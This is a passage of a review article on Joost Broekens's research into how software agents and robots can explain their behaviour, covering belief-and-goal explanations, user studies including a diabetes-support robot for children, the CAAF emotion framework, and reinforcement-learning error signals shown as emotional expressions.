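# Joost Broekens on emotional expression as an explanation of agent behaviour

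## Explaining an agent by its beliefs and goals, 2010 to 2017

Joost Broekens is a computer scientist who leads a research group on affective computing and human-robot interaction at Leiden University. Affective computing studies how machines can recognise, simulate and show emotion. Leiden University's profile, *Joost Broekens*, also lists explainability among his interests. Since 2010, he and his colleagues have published studies on how software agents and robots can make their behaviour understandable to their users.

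Explainable AI refers to methods for explaining what an AI system did or decided. Much of the field works on machine-learning models and identifies the pixels or other input features that most influenced a classification. Broekens works mainly on agents, which are programs that perceive their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out, sometimes as robots. Users usually want to know why an agent did something. An explanation that comes from the agent itself is called a self-explanation.

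People routinely explain each other's behaviour by beliefs, desires and emotions, a practice called folk psychology. They might say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain, or that a man left early because he wanted to catch his train. Such explanations rest on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the assumption that an agent acts for reasons. Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, a doctoral thesis that Broekens co-supervised, uses folk psychology as the model for what a robot should tell its users.

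The model especially suits BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents. These programs choose actions using explicitly stored beliefs, which are statements about the world, and desires or goals, which are outcomes the program should bring about. An intention is a course of action the program has committed to. These terms name data structures, so one can use them without deciding whether the machine has a mind. Because the program uses the stored entries to select an action, an explanation that cites them identifies what produced the behaviour. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) has no such entries. Its behaviour comes from learned numerical values, with no written reason for any particular action. Broekens later took a different approach to explaining learning agents.

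### Reasons, valuings and emotions

This work draws throughout on the psychologist Bertram Malle's account, in which a reason is something in light of which a person decided to act. In *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason is that she thought he had broken the window. Even if she is a tyrant, that is not her reason, because she never reasoned from her own tyranny to the punishment. Her character belongs to the causal history of her reasons.

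Malle counts beliefs, desires and what he calls valuings, such as liking, enjoying or fearing something, as reasons. In Kaptein's account of the argument, a valuing differs from a belief because it cannot be false, and from a desire because people desire what they do not yet have but can value things they already have, such as a home.

The philosopher Sabine Döring holds that beliefs and desires often do not explain an action unless we also mention an emotion. This is easiest to show with expressive actions. A man who kicks a chair after a bad day at work does not think the kick will achieve anything, and "he was angry" is nearly the whole explanation. It is harder to show with actions that have a sensible purpose, such as hurrying across the street out of fear of a dangerous-looking stranger who was staring. A defender of beliefs and desires can reply that the person believed the stranger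 was dangerous and wanted to stay safe, so the fear adds nothing to the explanation. Döring answers that fear works rather like perception. It presents the stranger as dangerous and so supplies the grounds for that belief.

Philosophers have not settled this. In *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, Scarantino and Nielsen (2015) argue against several defenders of the older model that belief-desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. When a robot explains itself, the role of an emotion word in the explanation also matters a good deal. Knobe and Malle also list emotions, along with bodily states and traits, among the factors in a reason's causal history. "I was afraid you would forget your insulin" gives a consideration behind the action, whereas "I was in a bad mood" gives only a cause.

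Broekens's first studies of explanation put emotion aside and tested beliefs and goals alone.

### Two explanations from one tree

These studies used goal hierarchy trees, diagrams derived from a technique psychologists use to break complex human tasks into steps. The agent's main goal is at the top, sub-goals branch off below it, and the lowest branches end in actions. Each belief between the levels is a condition that must hold before the agent adopts the sub-goal or performs the action below it. If several actions qualify, the agent picks one at random, and if none does, it waits until its beliefs change.

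A program can take explanations directly from such a tree. In Kaptein's example, a robot that helps children with type 1 diabetes has told a fictional boy, Jimmy, to take dextrose, a fast-acting sugar, when his blood sugar drops too low (a "hypo"). The belief directly above this action in the tree is that Jimmy does not yet know how to correct his blood sugar during a hypo. The robot can offer this belief to explain what about Jimmy triggered the advice. It can also explain the advice's purpose by citing the parent goal, which is to teach Jimmy to cope with hypos. Both explanations are true of the program.

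Harbers, Broekens and colleagues point out in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that two goal trees can produce the same behaviour but different explanations. Suppose a designer puts cycling and driving under the goal of going to the shop. An agent that cites the parent goal will say that it is cycling to the shop because it wants to go to the shop. Such an explanation can be faithful to the program and still useless to the person who hears it. Their remedy is to cite the goal one level higher, which is to buy ingredients.

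### Cooks, sailors and novices

Harbers and colleagues based their 2010 guidelines on three small studies. Eight instructors of the Royal Netherlands Navy, all experts in fighting fires aboard ship, played through a training simulation and then explained twelve actions of its virtual characters. Their own explanations were short. Of the 88 they gave, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two, and the researchers could classify every element as a belief or a goal. When the instructors then chose from a list of explanations generated from the tree, they picked a goal about three times out of four. Twenty people with no knowledge of firefighting did a similar exercise for sixteen actions of a leading firefighter at a house fire. On average across those actions, they preferred the belief directly above the action 64% of the time.

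Broekens led the remaining study, *Do you get it? User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, published the same year with Harbers and colleagues. They chose pancake-making as the domain because people who know how to do it are easy to find. Thirty participants rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5. One group of ten saw parent goals, another saw enabling beliefs, and the third saw whatever goal or action came next. Depending on the kind of action, parent goals scored between 2.9 and 3.2 for usefulness and beliefs between 2.4 and 2.8. Explanations citing the next goal or action scored highest for some actions (3.4) and badly for the rest. Participants also marked on the tree what they would cite themselves, choosing 1.7 elements on average, often a belief together with a goal.

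So people who knew the task leaned towards goals, and novices leaned towards beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that an outsider can guess a goal fairly easily but has more trouble guessing a belief, so that the belief tells a novice more. Experts may also attend more to the larger picture. It is a plausible idea, but the overall figures flatter it. Actions relate to their parent goal in different ways, and the two firefighting studies did not use the same mix:

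| How the action relates to its goal | Navy instructors choosing a belief | Novices choosing a belief |
|---|---|---|
| All actions needed, any order | 17% | 50% |
| All actions needed, fixed order | 28% | 34% |
| Exactly one of several alternatives | not tested | 85% |
| Only if a condition holds | not tested | 97% |

Much of the novices' preference for beliefs comes from kinds of action that the instructors never saw. When an action happens only under a certain condition, anybody would naturally explain it by naming the condition. For actions in a fixed order, the groups hardly differ, and the novices, too, chose goals more often than beliefs. In the pancake study, however, participants rated goals above beliefs even for choices among alternatives (3.0 against 2.4). Expertise may well matter, but the three studies also differ in task and in how people gave their answers, so we can't tell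 from them how much it matters.

Harbers and colleagues did not need to settle the point to give practical advice. They recommend that, by default, an agent give both the belief directly above the action and the parent goal.

### Children and parents at a diabetes camp

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, asked whether the preference differs between children and adults. They worked within PAL (Personal Assistant for a Healthy Lifestyle), a European project to help children aged about 7 to 14 learn to manage type 1 diabetes themselves. Children met the Nao, a small humanoid robot, in hospitals and at camps, and used an avatar of it at home, along with quizzes, sorting games and a diabetes diary. The project later hosted a study of emotional explanations that lasted about three months.

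The researchers expected adults to favour goals more strongly than children do, partly because, according to research on adult education, adults want to know the purpose of an instruction, while children tend to accept that it will be useful some day. At a camp that the Dutch diabetes association helped find participants for, they obtained usable answers from 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 of the parents. The robot described nine things it had done for Jimmy and explained each one twice, once by a belief and once by a goal, while a laptop showed the text. For each action, participants had to mark exactly one explanation, the one that best helped them understand why the robot had acted as it did.

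Both groups preferred goals. The median child chose the goal in 67% of the scenarios (p = .007 against an even split) and the median parent in 78% (p < .001). The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = .042, effect size r = .33). The test had nine scenarios, so the median parent chose the goal in seven and the median child in six, a difference of one scenario.

Kaptein offers two possible explanations for the difference between adults and children. Adults may simply want to hear the goal, or children may be more eager to take the robot's perspective, which understanding a belief requires more than understanding a goal does. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kaptein also argues that age is the only likely source of the difference in this sample, since parents and children deal with the same illness and the same caregivers, and even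 share genes. That conclusion seems too quick, because a parent hears a story about Jimmy as someone who teaches a child to handle diabetes, while a child hears it as the pupil.

The camp setting also limited the study. Children took part in groups of two or three and adults in groups of four or five, and everyone in a group heard the same scenarios in the same order. The researchers balanced the orders across groups and forbade discussion, but the statistical test still treated each person as independent. All participants knew diabetes well, so the study could not check the 2010 expertise hypothesis with novices. It covered one robot in one domain and measured only preference. Participants reported which sentence helped them more, but nobody checked whether they could then predict the robot's next action or judge when to rely on it. Kaptein proposes testing effects on behaviour and trust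 next.

### Goals and beliefs since then

In 2024 a different team, Kopecka, Such and Luck, tested the 2010 advice to give the belief and the goal together. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, they asked 468 people in the United Kingdom to rate the usefulness of explanations for 28 actions by a household robot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant saw seven explanations that gave a belief, seven that gave a goal, seven that gave both and seven that only restated the action. The median score out of 49 was 42 for the combined explanations, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements. The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant.

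In a further analysis, Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the restatements from that person's other scores, and beliefs then ranked significantly higher than goals. This should not carry much weight, because subtracting the same number from all of a person's scores cannot change their order. The new result must come from ranking three types instead of four and correcting for fewer comparisons.

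Participants only read about the robot, and the combined explanations may have had an advantage only because they contain more information than either part alone. Even so, this is much better evidence than the camp study, because the hypotheses were registered in advance and there were twelve times as many participants. It suggests that goals and beliefs seemed to compete partly because people were forced to choose between them. The case for tailoring explanations to the listener also looks weaker than it did in 2017. People who considered the robot rational gave higher ratings to beliefs, goals and combinations, and people who liked the robot gave higher ratings to every kind of explanation, including restatements.

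Researchers still study agents with explicit beliefs and goals. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) stress that many kinds of AI system besides machine-learning models could benefit from generating explanations. But researchers also want to explain agents whose programs contain no tree of beliefs and goals to read. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that uses observed behaviour to record how often an agent moves from one state to another and by which action. An analyst then proposes a desire, such as avoiding a collision, and calculates the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil it from its present state. If that probability is high when a self-driving car brakes, the explanation is that the car intended to avoid a collision.

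In a BDI agent, the belief and goal above an action cause it by design, but here an analyst infers them and can be wrong. A high probability may reflect what the agent tends to choose, or only that its surroundings make the outcome easy to reach. Montese is working on a measure that separates the two. Existing methods also assume that an agent pursues a single goal, or the most likely of several, but a car changing lanes has two goals at once, to get across and to stay safe. Montese leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible when an agent includes large language models.

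## Adding emotions to the explanation and testing it with people, 2016 to 2020

While Broekens and Kaptein were comparing explanations based on goals with those based on beliefs, they were also working on emotion, which both kinds leave out. In *The role of emotion in self-explanations by cognitive agents* (2017), they, Koen Hindriks and Mark Neerincx argued that an agent with simulated emotions could use them in three ways to explain itself.

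The agent can explain its emotion. If a robot looks disappointed at the end of a quiz, a child may well ask why, and the robot can answer by saying what it wanted and expected. The emotion can also help the agent choose what to mention. Dozens of beliefs and goals may bear on a single action, which is more than people want to hear. A strong emotion points to a particular belief and desire, so the agent can treat those as the important ones. Finally, the agent can name the emotion in its explanation, as in "I was hoping you would get this one right".

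An agent can do any of these without the others. For example, it could choose its reasons by emotion without using emotion words, or use emotion words without simulating any emotion. The distinction matters because the studies with people tested only emotion words.

In *Self-explanations of a cognitive agent by citing goals and emotions* (2018), Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues describe a quiz-playing Nao robot that explains its behaviour by citing its goals and simulated emotions. They call it a first proof of concept. Valle-Cruz, López-Chau and colleagues took up the idea in *Emotion-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Personality, Emotion, and Mood Simulation* (2022) and added personality and mood to the simulation, but they ran it on eight formal test cases rather than with people who needed an explanation.

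### Computing an emotion from a belief and a desire

To be more than a manner of speaking, the agent's emotions must follow from its beliefs and desires by definite rules. Psychologists have several theories of appraisal, the process of evaluating an event against one's desires, which results in an emotion. But they wrote these theories to explain people, so programmers have to guess many of the details. Computer scientists most often use the OCC model, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, which covers more than 20 emotions. A program that implements all of it must make 12 kinds of judgement, including how much somebody deserved an event, and a BDI agent doesn't store the information needed to judge that.

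Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, in *CAAF* (2016), chose the belief-desire theory of emotion instead, because it needs little more than a BDI agent already has. The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein had worked out a computational version of the theory. His *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind* (2009) gives the example of Mary, who wants a certain Mr Schroiber to become chancellor. She is happy about his election once she is certain it has happened, without also having to judge that it is good for her.

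Reisenzein argues for leaving that judgement out. People value their health highly, yet the thought "I am healthy, and that is good for me" rarely brings them joy. Belief-desire theory can explain this, since the desire was fulfilled long ago and nothing has changed. Reisenzein compares the mechanisms behind emotions to sense organs that monitor a person's own beliefs and desires instead of the outside world, and signal when something important in them changes. If that is right, it makes sense for an agent to use its emotions to decide which beliefs and desires to mention. In an experiment by Reisenzein and Junge, people rated their surprise, disappointment and relief after wins and losses in a lottery, and the ratings generally fitted the predictions of belief-desire theory.

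In CAAF, the Cognitive Affective Agent programming Framework, an agent stores each belief with a certainty and each desire with a strength, both between 0 and 1. Ordinary BDI agents can work with beliefs that are either true or false, but such an agent could never hope for a job, because it would have no belief about getting it until the decision arrived. Whenever a belief or desire changes, CAAF computes the resulting emotions. In the rules below, u is the strength of the desire, c the certainty before the change and c′ the certainty after it. The last column uses the example of an agent that wants a new job at strength 0.9 and, after a decent interview, thinks it 0.6 likely that it will get it.

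| Emotion | Condition | Intensity | The job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Wanted, still uncertain | c′ × u | 0.54 |
| Fear | Wanted, still uncertain | (1 − c′) × u | 0.36 |
| Happiness | Wanted, now certainly true | u | 0.9 |
| Surprise | Now certainly true | 1 − c | 0.4 |
| Relief | Wanted, now certainly true | 1 − c | 0.4 |
| Unhappiness | Wanted, now certainly false | u | 0.9 |
| Surprise | Now certainly false | c | 0.6 |
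| Disappointment | Wanted, now certainly false | c | 0.6 |

While the agent waits, it has hope of 0.54 and fear of 0.36. If it gets the job, it has happiness of 0.9, with surprise and relief of 0.4 each. If it does not, it has unhappiness of 0.9, with surprise and disappointment of 0.6 each. CAAF stores every emotion with the proposition it is about, here "I got a new job", which would let an agent trace the emotion back to its reasons. The stored emotions then fade at a rate the programmer can set for each kind.

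The store soon fills up, so CAAF can also summarise it. For each kind of emotion, it combines the separate intensities i into one value, log₂(Σ 2^(10i)) / 10. For example, happiness of 0.7 about a job, 0.6 about a car and 0.3 about dinner out gives 0.76 overall, slightly more than the strongest of the three. This value helps in deciding whether a robot should smile, but it is less useful for an explanation because it doesn't record what the agent is happy about. Kaptein and colleagues also proved that the agent can save work by computing its emotions only after a batch of updates, provided each update concerns a different proposition.

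CAAF's rules differ from Reisenzein's in two places, and both would matter to an agent that chose its explanations by the strength of its emotions. Reisenzein makes disappointment and relief depend on how much the person cared. In the simplest version of his formulas, failing to get the job brings disappointment of 0.54, equal to the earlier hope. Getting it brings relief of 0.36, equal to the earlier fear, if failure was as unwanted as the job was wanted. In CAAF, the desire must exist, but its strength makes no difference. An agent that wanted the job at 0.05 would be just as disappointed as one that wanted it at 0.9.

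The other departure from Reisenzein, for whom people fear things they do not want to happen, is in how CAAF derives fear. CAAF has no negative desires, so it bases fear on the chance of not getting something the agent wants. If an agent's desire to win the lottery has a strength of 0.9 and it believes it has a one in a hundred chance of winning, its fear is 0.89, although hardly anyone who buys a lottery ticket is afraid of losing.

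Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that seven emotions may be too few. The framework does not include anger, gratitude or remorse. Reisenzein has suggested covering some social emotions by giving agents desires for other people's good. Pity would then be displeasure at another's misfortune, but anger probably also requires the agent to represent norms.

### How people explain an upset robot

CAAF could supply an agent with emotions, but this left open whether people want emotions in an explanation of what a robot did. Kaptein approached this question by asking whether people themselves use emotions to explain a robot's behaviour. Psychologists had paid little attention to such explanations even for human behaviour. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2016) point out in *Emotions in lay explanations of behavior* that earlier work mostly treated emotion as a cause of unintentional behaviour, such as crying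 when sad.

The experiment used short films in which a character named Bob did something distressing to another named Robin. A man, a woman or the humanoid robot Pepper played Robin, and the researchers animated the robot to move much like the human actors. Each film took place in either a museum or a health-care setting. Robin responded in one of seven coping styles, or ways of dealing with a stressful situation: confronting Bob, distancing, self-control, accepting responsibility, escape-avoidance (wishing the problem would go away), solving the problem, or seeing it in a more positive light.

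Kaptein recruited 577 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 547 after excluding those who did not pay attention or gave unusable answers. Each person saw one version. They had to type an answer to "Why did Robin respond in that way?" before any other question about Robin. LIWC, a text-analysis program, scored each answer by how many emotion words it contained.

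Explanations of the human actors scored 9.44 on average and explanations of the robot 7.37 (p = .001), a small difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Of the explanations of the robot, 27.6% had no emotion words, compared with 21.3% for the humans. The gap was wider among the most emotional answers, with 22% of the explanations of humans scoring above 15, compared with 9% for the robot. Kaptein concludes that people use emotions to explain what robots do, though somewhat less than for humans.

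The problem is that the program can give a high score to an answer that attributes no emotion to Robin. Kaptein prints eight of the answers with their scores, and most of the scores match a simple percentage of words. "She was frustrated with him for being stubborn" scores 25, so the program must have counted two of its eight words. In that answer, Robin's own emotion explains what Robin did. Another answer, which describes Robin as "programmed to respond this way to customers frustrations when they are lost", scores 14.3, about twice the robot average. Its writer was describing a machine that follows its program when customers are frustrated.

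Another answer is that Robin wanted to calm the customer down and make sure he was happy. This scores 15.4, but it gives a goal, as a BDI agent with no emotions could. Of the five printed answers that score above zero, only the one about frustration clearly explains Robin's behaviour by an emotion of Robin's. We can't tell from eight examples how common each kind of answer was among the 547, but they show that the 27.6% figure does not mean that the other 72.4% of people ascribed an emotion to the robot.

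The setting may also have led people to use emotion words. For three of the seven coping styles, people's explanations of the museum films were much more emotional than those of the health films. When Robin confronted Bob, for example, the museum film scored 10.90 and the health film 5.95. That gap is more than twice the average difference between humans and the robot. If the museum story featured a lost and frustrated visitor, as one of the printed answers suggests, people would have described the visitor that way whoever played Robin.

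In the thesis, Kaptein names a better instrument, Malle's coding scheme, in which trained readers sort the reasons in each explanation by hand. This takes far longer than a word count, but it could distinguish "the robot was frustrated" from "the customer was frustrated".

Viewers also rated which coping styles they saw. They recognised escape-avoidance in the human actors (4.6 out of 9) but not in the robot (1.8). The styles they perceived accounted for 7.4% of the variation in how emotional the explanations were for the human actors, and none of it for the robot. Kaptein infers that people use a slightly simpler model to attribute emotions to robots than to each other, and that designers can therefore use simpler models too. The missing correlation is weak evidence for this, because the measure mixes the robot's feelings with the customer's.

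The choice of films also limits what the result shows. Kaptein chose coping because it begins with an emotion, reasoning that if people did not use emotion words here, they would be unlikely to use them anywhere. The positive result tells us less than a negative one would have, because people might talk about feelings when a robot has just had a distressing encounter and still see no need to when it asks a quiz question. We also can't tell from people's words what they think a robot is. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) cites evidence that consciously believing a machine has a mind differs from unconsciously treating it as if it had one.

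The thesis lists this study as a submission to a special issue of *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*. It seems that no journal version was published under the same title.

### Three months of explanations for children with diabetes

In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) tested whether it helps when a robot uses emotion words. The study was part of the PAL diabetes project. Most earlier experiments on agents' explanations had lasted a single session. In this one, 48 Dutch and Italian children aged 6 to 14 had the Nao robot's avatar on a tablet at home for two and a half to three months, and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

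The avatar could explain why it asked a quiz question, why it gave a tip about diabetes, and why it recommended an activity. Each child rotated between three conditions. In one, the avatar gave cognitive explanations, which cite its beliefs or goals without emotion words, such as "I want you to learn how to recognise" high blood sugar. In another, it gave affective explanations, which use emotion words, so the same sentence began "It would make me happy if you learn". In the third, it gave no explanations.

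The team measured motivation by what the children did. One comparison failed because, for most quiz questions and tips, the children had to press a question mark to get an explanation, and only three did so in both styles. The explanations made no significant difference to how long children kept playing the quiz (p = .291) or how often they asked for another tip (p = .182).

The explanations did seem to affect whether children followed the avatar's recommendations. At log-in, the avatar showed a menu of four activities and recommended the top one. In the two conditions with explanations, it always gave its reason. Children followed the recommendation 7% of the time with a cognitive explanation, 11% with an affective one and 23% with none. The difference across the three conditions was significant (p = .037) and surprised the researchers, who had expected explanations to motivate children.

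A real effect is plausible, but 15 children are too few to establish it. Only 15 of the 48 could be included because the analysis needed data from all three conditions, and recommendations appeared only in the second of the project's two phases. Results also varied widely between children, with standard deviations larger than the averages. Children followed more recommendations without an explanation than with a cognitive one (p = .045) or an affective one (p = .025), but neither result meets the threshold of .0167 set by the usual correction for three comparisons. Cognitive and affective explanations did not differ significantly (p = .624). When the researchers pooled the two explained conditions in an additional test, children followed 9% of recommendations with an explanation and 23% without (p = .011). This is the study's strongest result, but the team had also tested two other outcomes,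 and correcting for those would push the overall p of .037 above the threshold too.

Kaptein suggests three reasons for this. Children may not have read the longer messages and picked activities more or less at random. They may have read them, decided they already knew what the activity would teach, and chosen something else. Or the explanation may have made them stubborn.

Random picking does not explain the numbers well. A child who picks at random from four activities will choose the recommended one 25% of the time, which is close to the rate without explanations. For the rate to fall to 7% or 11%, children must have avoided the recommended activity or closed the menu without choosing, which also counted as a refusal. If they were instead deciding that they already knew the material, the explanations were working and the lower rate is good news. The researchers could not tell these cases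 apart, because the project did not allow them to ask children why they had chosen an activity.

The content of the explanations makes the result even harder to interpret. One video might serve several unrelated goals, such as recognising low blood sugar, talking to friends about diabetes and eating more vegetables. A message can't list them all, so the program picked one at random, which Kaptein says is unlikely to be the best method. A child might therefore have heard a true but unhelpful reason for watching a video that would have been useful for another reason.

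### What the emotion words rested on

The affective explanations changed only the wording. The avatar cited the same randomly chosen goal in both styles, and neither used CAAF. No simulated emotion produced the phrase "It would make me happy" or helped select what the avatar mentioned. Of the three uses of emotion proposed in 2017, the experiment therefore tested only the emotion word, in its simplest form. Children who saw no difference between "I want you to" and "It would make me happy if you" were perhaps right, since the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

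Kaptein's thesis nevertheless concludes that robots should be able to use emotions in their explanations. Dutch doctoral candidates also submit a list of short propositions to defend, and Kaptein's first is firmer: "Robots must be able to use emotion words in their explanations." The third is that children can follow a robot's suggestions more often when it does not explain them.

The case for "must" rests on the video study and on philosophers such as Döring, who hold that people need emotions to explain one another's behaviour. Extending this to robots assumes that a robot's explanations work best when they resemble human ones. The diabetes study was a chance to check this assumption. It gave no sign that emotion words helped, but it was too small to show that they don't. "Might usefully be able to" would have been a fair summary of the evidence in 2020.

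Kaptein kept CAAF out of the experiment for practical reasons. Using it would have given the researchers less control over the exact phrasing and made the comparison between the conditions less clean. CAAF also computes several emotions at once, such as both hope and fear for an agent waiting to see whether a child has understood something. According to Kaptein, nobody yet knew which emotions an agent should mention or when. To start finding out, Kaptein proposes in the thesis that the robot repeat the explanations viewers typed about the films, so that researchers can see how other people respond.

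## Showing a learning agent's state through emotional expression, from 2018

Rules like CAAF's need beliefs and desires, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning has only learned numbers. To explain such an agent, Broekens takes one number that it already computes in order to learn and displays it as an emotion through a face, a posture or a voice. Onlookers can then see whether things are going better or worse than the agent expected, though not why it acted as it did.

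### Better or worse than expected

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number the agent receives after an action, positive for encouragement and negative for punishment. Rewards often come late. A robot learning to fetch drinks may get nothing until it hands over the glass, so it needs some other way to tell that reaching the kitchen was progress. It therefore learns a value V for each state it can be in, which is the total future reward it expects from there. Later rewards count for less, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. After every move, the agent compares what it expected with what it has found:

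temporal difference error = reward + γV(next state) − V(state)

It then corrects the old value by a fraction of the error. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) writes the formula with action values, which measure how good it is to take a particular action in a particular state, and says the difference is not important for the theory.

The theory (TDRL theory for short) holds that all emotions are manifestations of temporal difference errors, and that joy is a positive error and distress a negative one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is in a state worth 5. If it moves to a state worth 8 and receives no reward, the error is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = +2.2, which is joy. If it moves to a state worth 3 and receives no reward, the error is 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3, which is distress.

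Joy fades with repetition. If the agent corrects its values by half of each error, repeating the good move produces joy of 2.2, then 1.1, then 0.55, until the first state is worth 7.2 and the move brings no joy. If the same move then leads to the state worth 3, the error is −4.5, about twice the distress it would have caused at the start.

Hope and fear are errors the agent produces by imagining a move. If the agent only imagines itself in the state worth 3, the −2.3 counts as fear. To imagine a move, it needs a model of what its actions are likely to lead to, which many reinforcement learning agents lack. Broekens gives the example of a family outing. His six-year-old son climbs rocks without fear, while his wife is afraid at the edge of a ravine even though she is holding the boy firmly, because she can imagine him falling.

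Relief corrects an earlier fear, and disappointment an earlier hope. Suppose the agent moves from its state worth 5 to another state worth 5, without reward. The error is −0.5, a mild distress, because the reward it expected is no closer. If hope had raised the value of the first state to 6, the same move would give −1.5, a disappointment. If fear had lowered it to 4, the move would give +0.5, a relief. Broekens uses these two terms only for creatures that can realise they are correcting something they had anticipated.

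The error matches how people feel better than the reward or the value does. Someone who loses half of a million and someone who wins a first half-million end up with the same amount but feel very different. Values also settle at a fixed level once the agent has learned its task, whereas people get used to good and bad fortune. For the same reason, Broekens gave up the part of a model he published with Elmer Jacobs and Catholijn Jonker in 2015 that derived hope and fear from the value of a state.

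The theory excludes many things people ordinarily call emotions. It leaves out surprise, which CAAF had included two years earlier, because an event can be unexpected without being good or bad. Broekens classes surprise with confusion and flow as a condition of information processing, and grants that this is partly a matter of definition. The theory treats pain, hunger and disgust at a foul taste as fixed signals that feed into the reward, and rage, startle and sexual drive as hard-wired responses. Anger and guilt belong in the theory, but they require an agent to work out who was responsible for an event, which standard reinforcement learning does not provide for. Broekens leaves music and humour unexplained.

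Leaving out surprise makes emotional expression less useful as an explanation. A robot that finds a door where it expected a wall will show nothing if the door doesn't affect its rewards, though a teacher might well want to know that the robot's expectation was wrong.

Broekens does not claim that learning machines feel anything. He writes that they simulate emotions, and that a weather simulation does not create rain. A display could be useful to a teacher even if the theory is wrong about human emotion. But people will read a robot's face as they read human faces, so it matters whether the errors rise and fall roughly as joy and fear do.

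### Joy, fear and regret in simulation

The evidence comes mostly from simulations. *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* (Broekens and Chetouani, 2021) describes the simplest one, in which an agent learns its way through a 10-by-10 maze. Its errors become smaller and rarer as it learns, which resembles the way joy wears off. Broekens also describes work with Thomas Moerland and Jonker on an agent walking along a slippery cliff. The agent showed more fear when it was closer to the cliff, when it imagined more possible futures, and when it assumed that its own future actions would be more random. The last result matches the psychological finding that people who feel in control are less afraid.

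With Tim Baarslag, Broekens then varied how the agent computes its error. In *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014), agents that calculated it optimistically took more risks and kept gambling, with less fear and more intense joy. A later simulation dealt with regret. In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023) call the results for fear, hope and regret plausible and say they base this on a theoretical analysis of the simulated intensities.

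This is modest support. Errors are expected to shrink as an agent learns, since the algorithm is designed to shrink them. The cliff and gambling results are more interesting because nobody programmed those patterns in directly, but they match general tendencies rather than measurements. Broekens sets three tests for naming a learning signal after an emotion: it should be consistent with theories of emotion, reproduce general patterns such as habituation, and reproduce the intensities that people report in experiments. In 2018 he considered the first two met and left the third to future work.

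### What a teacher could read from a robot

Broekens and Mohamed Chetouani, a roboticist at Sorbonne University, turned the theory into a proposal for explainable robots. The problem they address is that when a learning robot does something pointless, a person watching can't tell whether it is exploring or acting on a bad estimate. Exploring is fine, because the robot must sometimes try actions it doesn't rate as best to find out what they lead to, but a bad estimate calls for correction.

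Broekens and Chetouani imagine a new household robot wandering around a bedroom. Its owner thinks it is lost and leads it back to the living room, but it returns to the bedroom. In a second version, the robot expresses emotions. It looks happy as it wanders, distressed when the owner leads it away, and afraid when the owner keeps doing so. The owner concludes that it is learning something and leaves it alone. When asked for a drink, the robot shows hope and heads out of the room, which shows that it was not lost. The owner, as the robot's teacher, can compare how well the robot estimates it is doing and what it expects with what it is actually doing, and decide whether to step in. The same model could interpret the owner's feelings, treating anger at the robot as a negative error and encouragement as a kind of hope supplied from outside.

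Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers and sorted them by what produces the emotions, which emotions result and what the emotions do. Some robots in this literature derive emotions from simulated bodily needs, so that hunger causes distress. Others appraise events by separate rules, or have fixed reactions such as frustration at bumping into a wall. Broekens and Chetouani prefer to derive emotions from rewards and values because this needs no extra mechanism. They also hope for a common standard, so that the same expression would mean the same thing on different robots.

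In the bedroom story, the robot is happy because its designers reward it for reducing its uncertainty. Many robots instead explore by occasionally acting at random, and for them the choice between state values and action values, which Broekens sets aside, matters. In the earlier example of the move to the state worth 3, a robot that keeps state values gets an error of −2.3 and looks distressed, while one that keeps action values, and has learned that this move is worth 2.7, gets an error of zero and looks calm. The owner can't tell from either expression that the robot was exploring. A calm expression also doesn't mean that the robot has learned well, because a robot stuck in a mediocre routine expects mediocre results and shows no distress when it gets them.

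A more basic objection is that the error is a single number, which shows how much an event changed the agent's expectations but not which feature of the event mattered. The +2.2 in the example came from reaching a better state, but a reward of 2.7 on the way to a state worth 5 would produce the same smile. The error also comes after the action, so it can't be why the agent chose it. Explaining the choice would require comparing the values of the available actions before the move. A smiling robot therefore doesn't explain why it acted, as a BDI agent does when it cites the goal above its action.

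The reply is that the smile comes from the quantity that drives learning. An agent whose error is positive will rate that action higher next time, whereas nothing in the diabetes avatar corresponded to "It would make me happy". This is an advantage because the expression reflects something real in the agent, but it doesn't make the expression more informative. How faithfully the expression reflects the agent's state also depends on how designers translate the number into a face. Broekens and Chetouani mention unpublished work in which the robot's expression did not vary with the size of the reward, and they leave open how strong an expression should be and how long it should last. They also ask whether a robot that keeps failing should look frustrated instead of distressed, and point out that people who see a robot look afraid will expect it to do something about the danger.

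### Trying it on human teachers

Matarese and Sciutti (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, tested the idea with 23 people. The humanoid robot iCub had to learn a fixed sequence of balls, choosing from five on a table, and participants rated its choices with a joystick from −100 to +100. Each person taught it in both mechanical sessions, where it only pointed, and human-like sessions. In the human-like sessions, its face reacted to the temporal difference error, it looked at a ball before pointing to it, and when it was uncertain it first moved its hand in mid-air.

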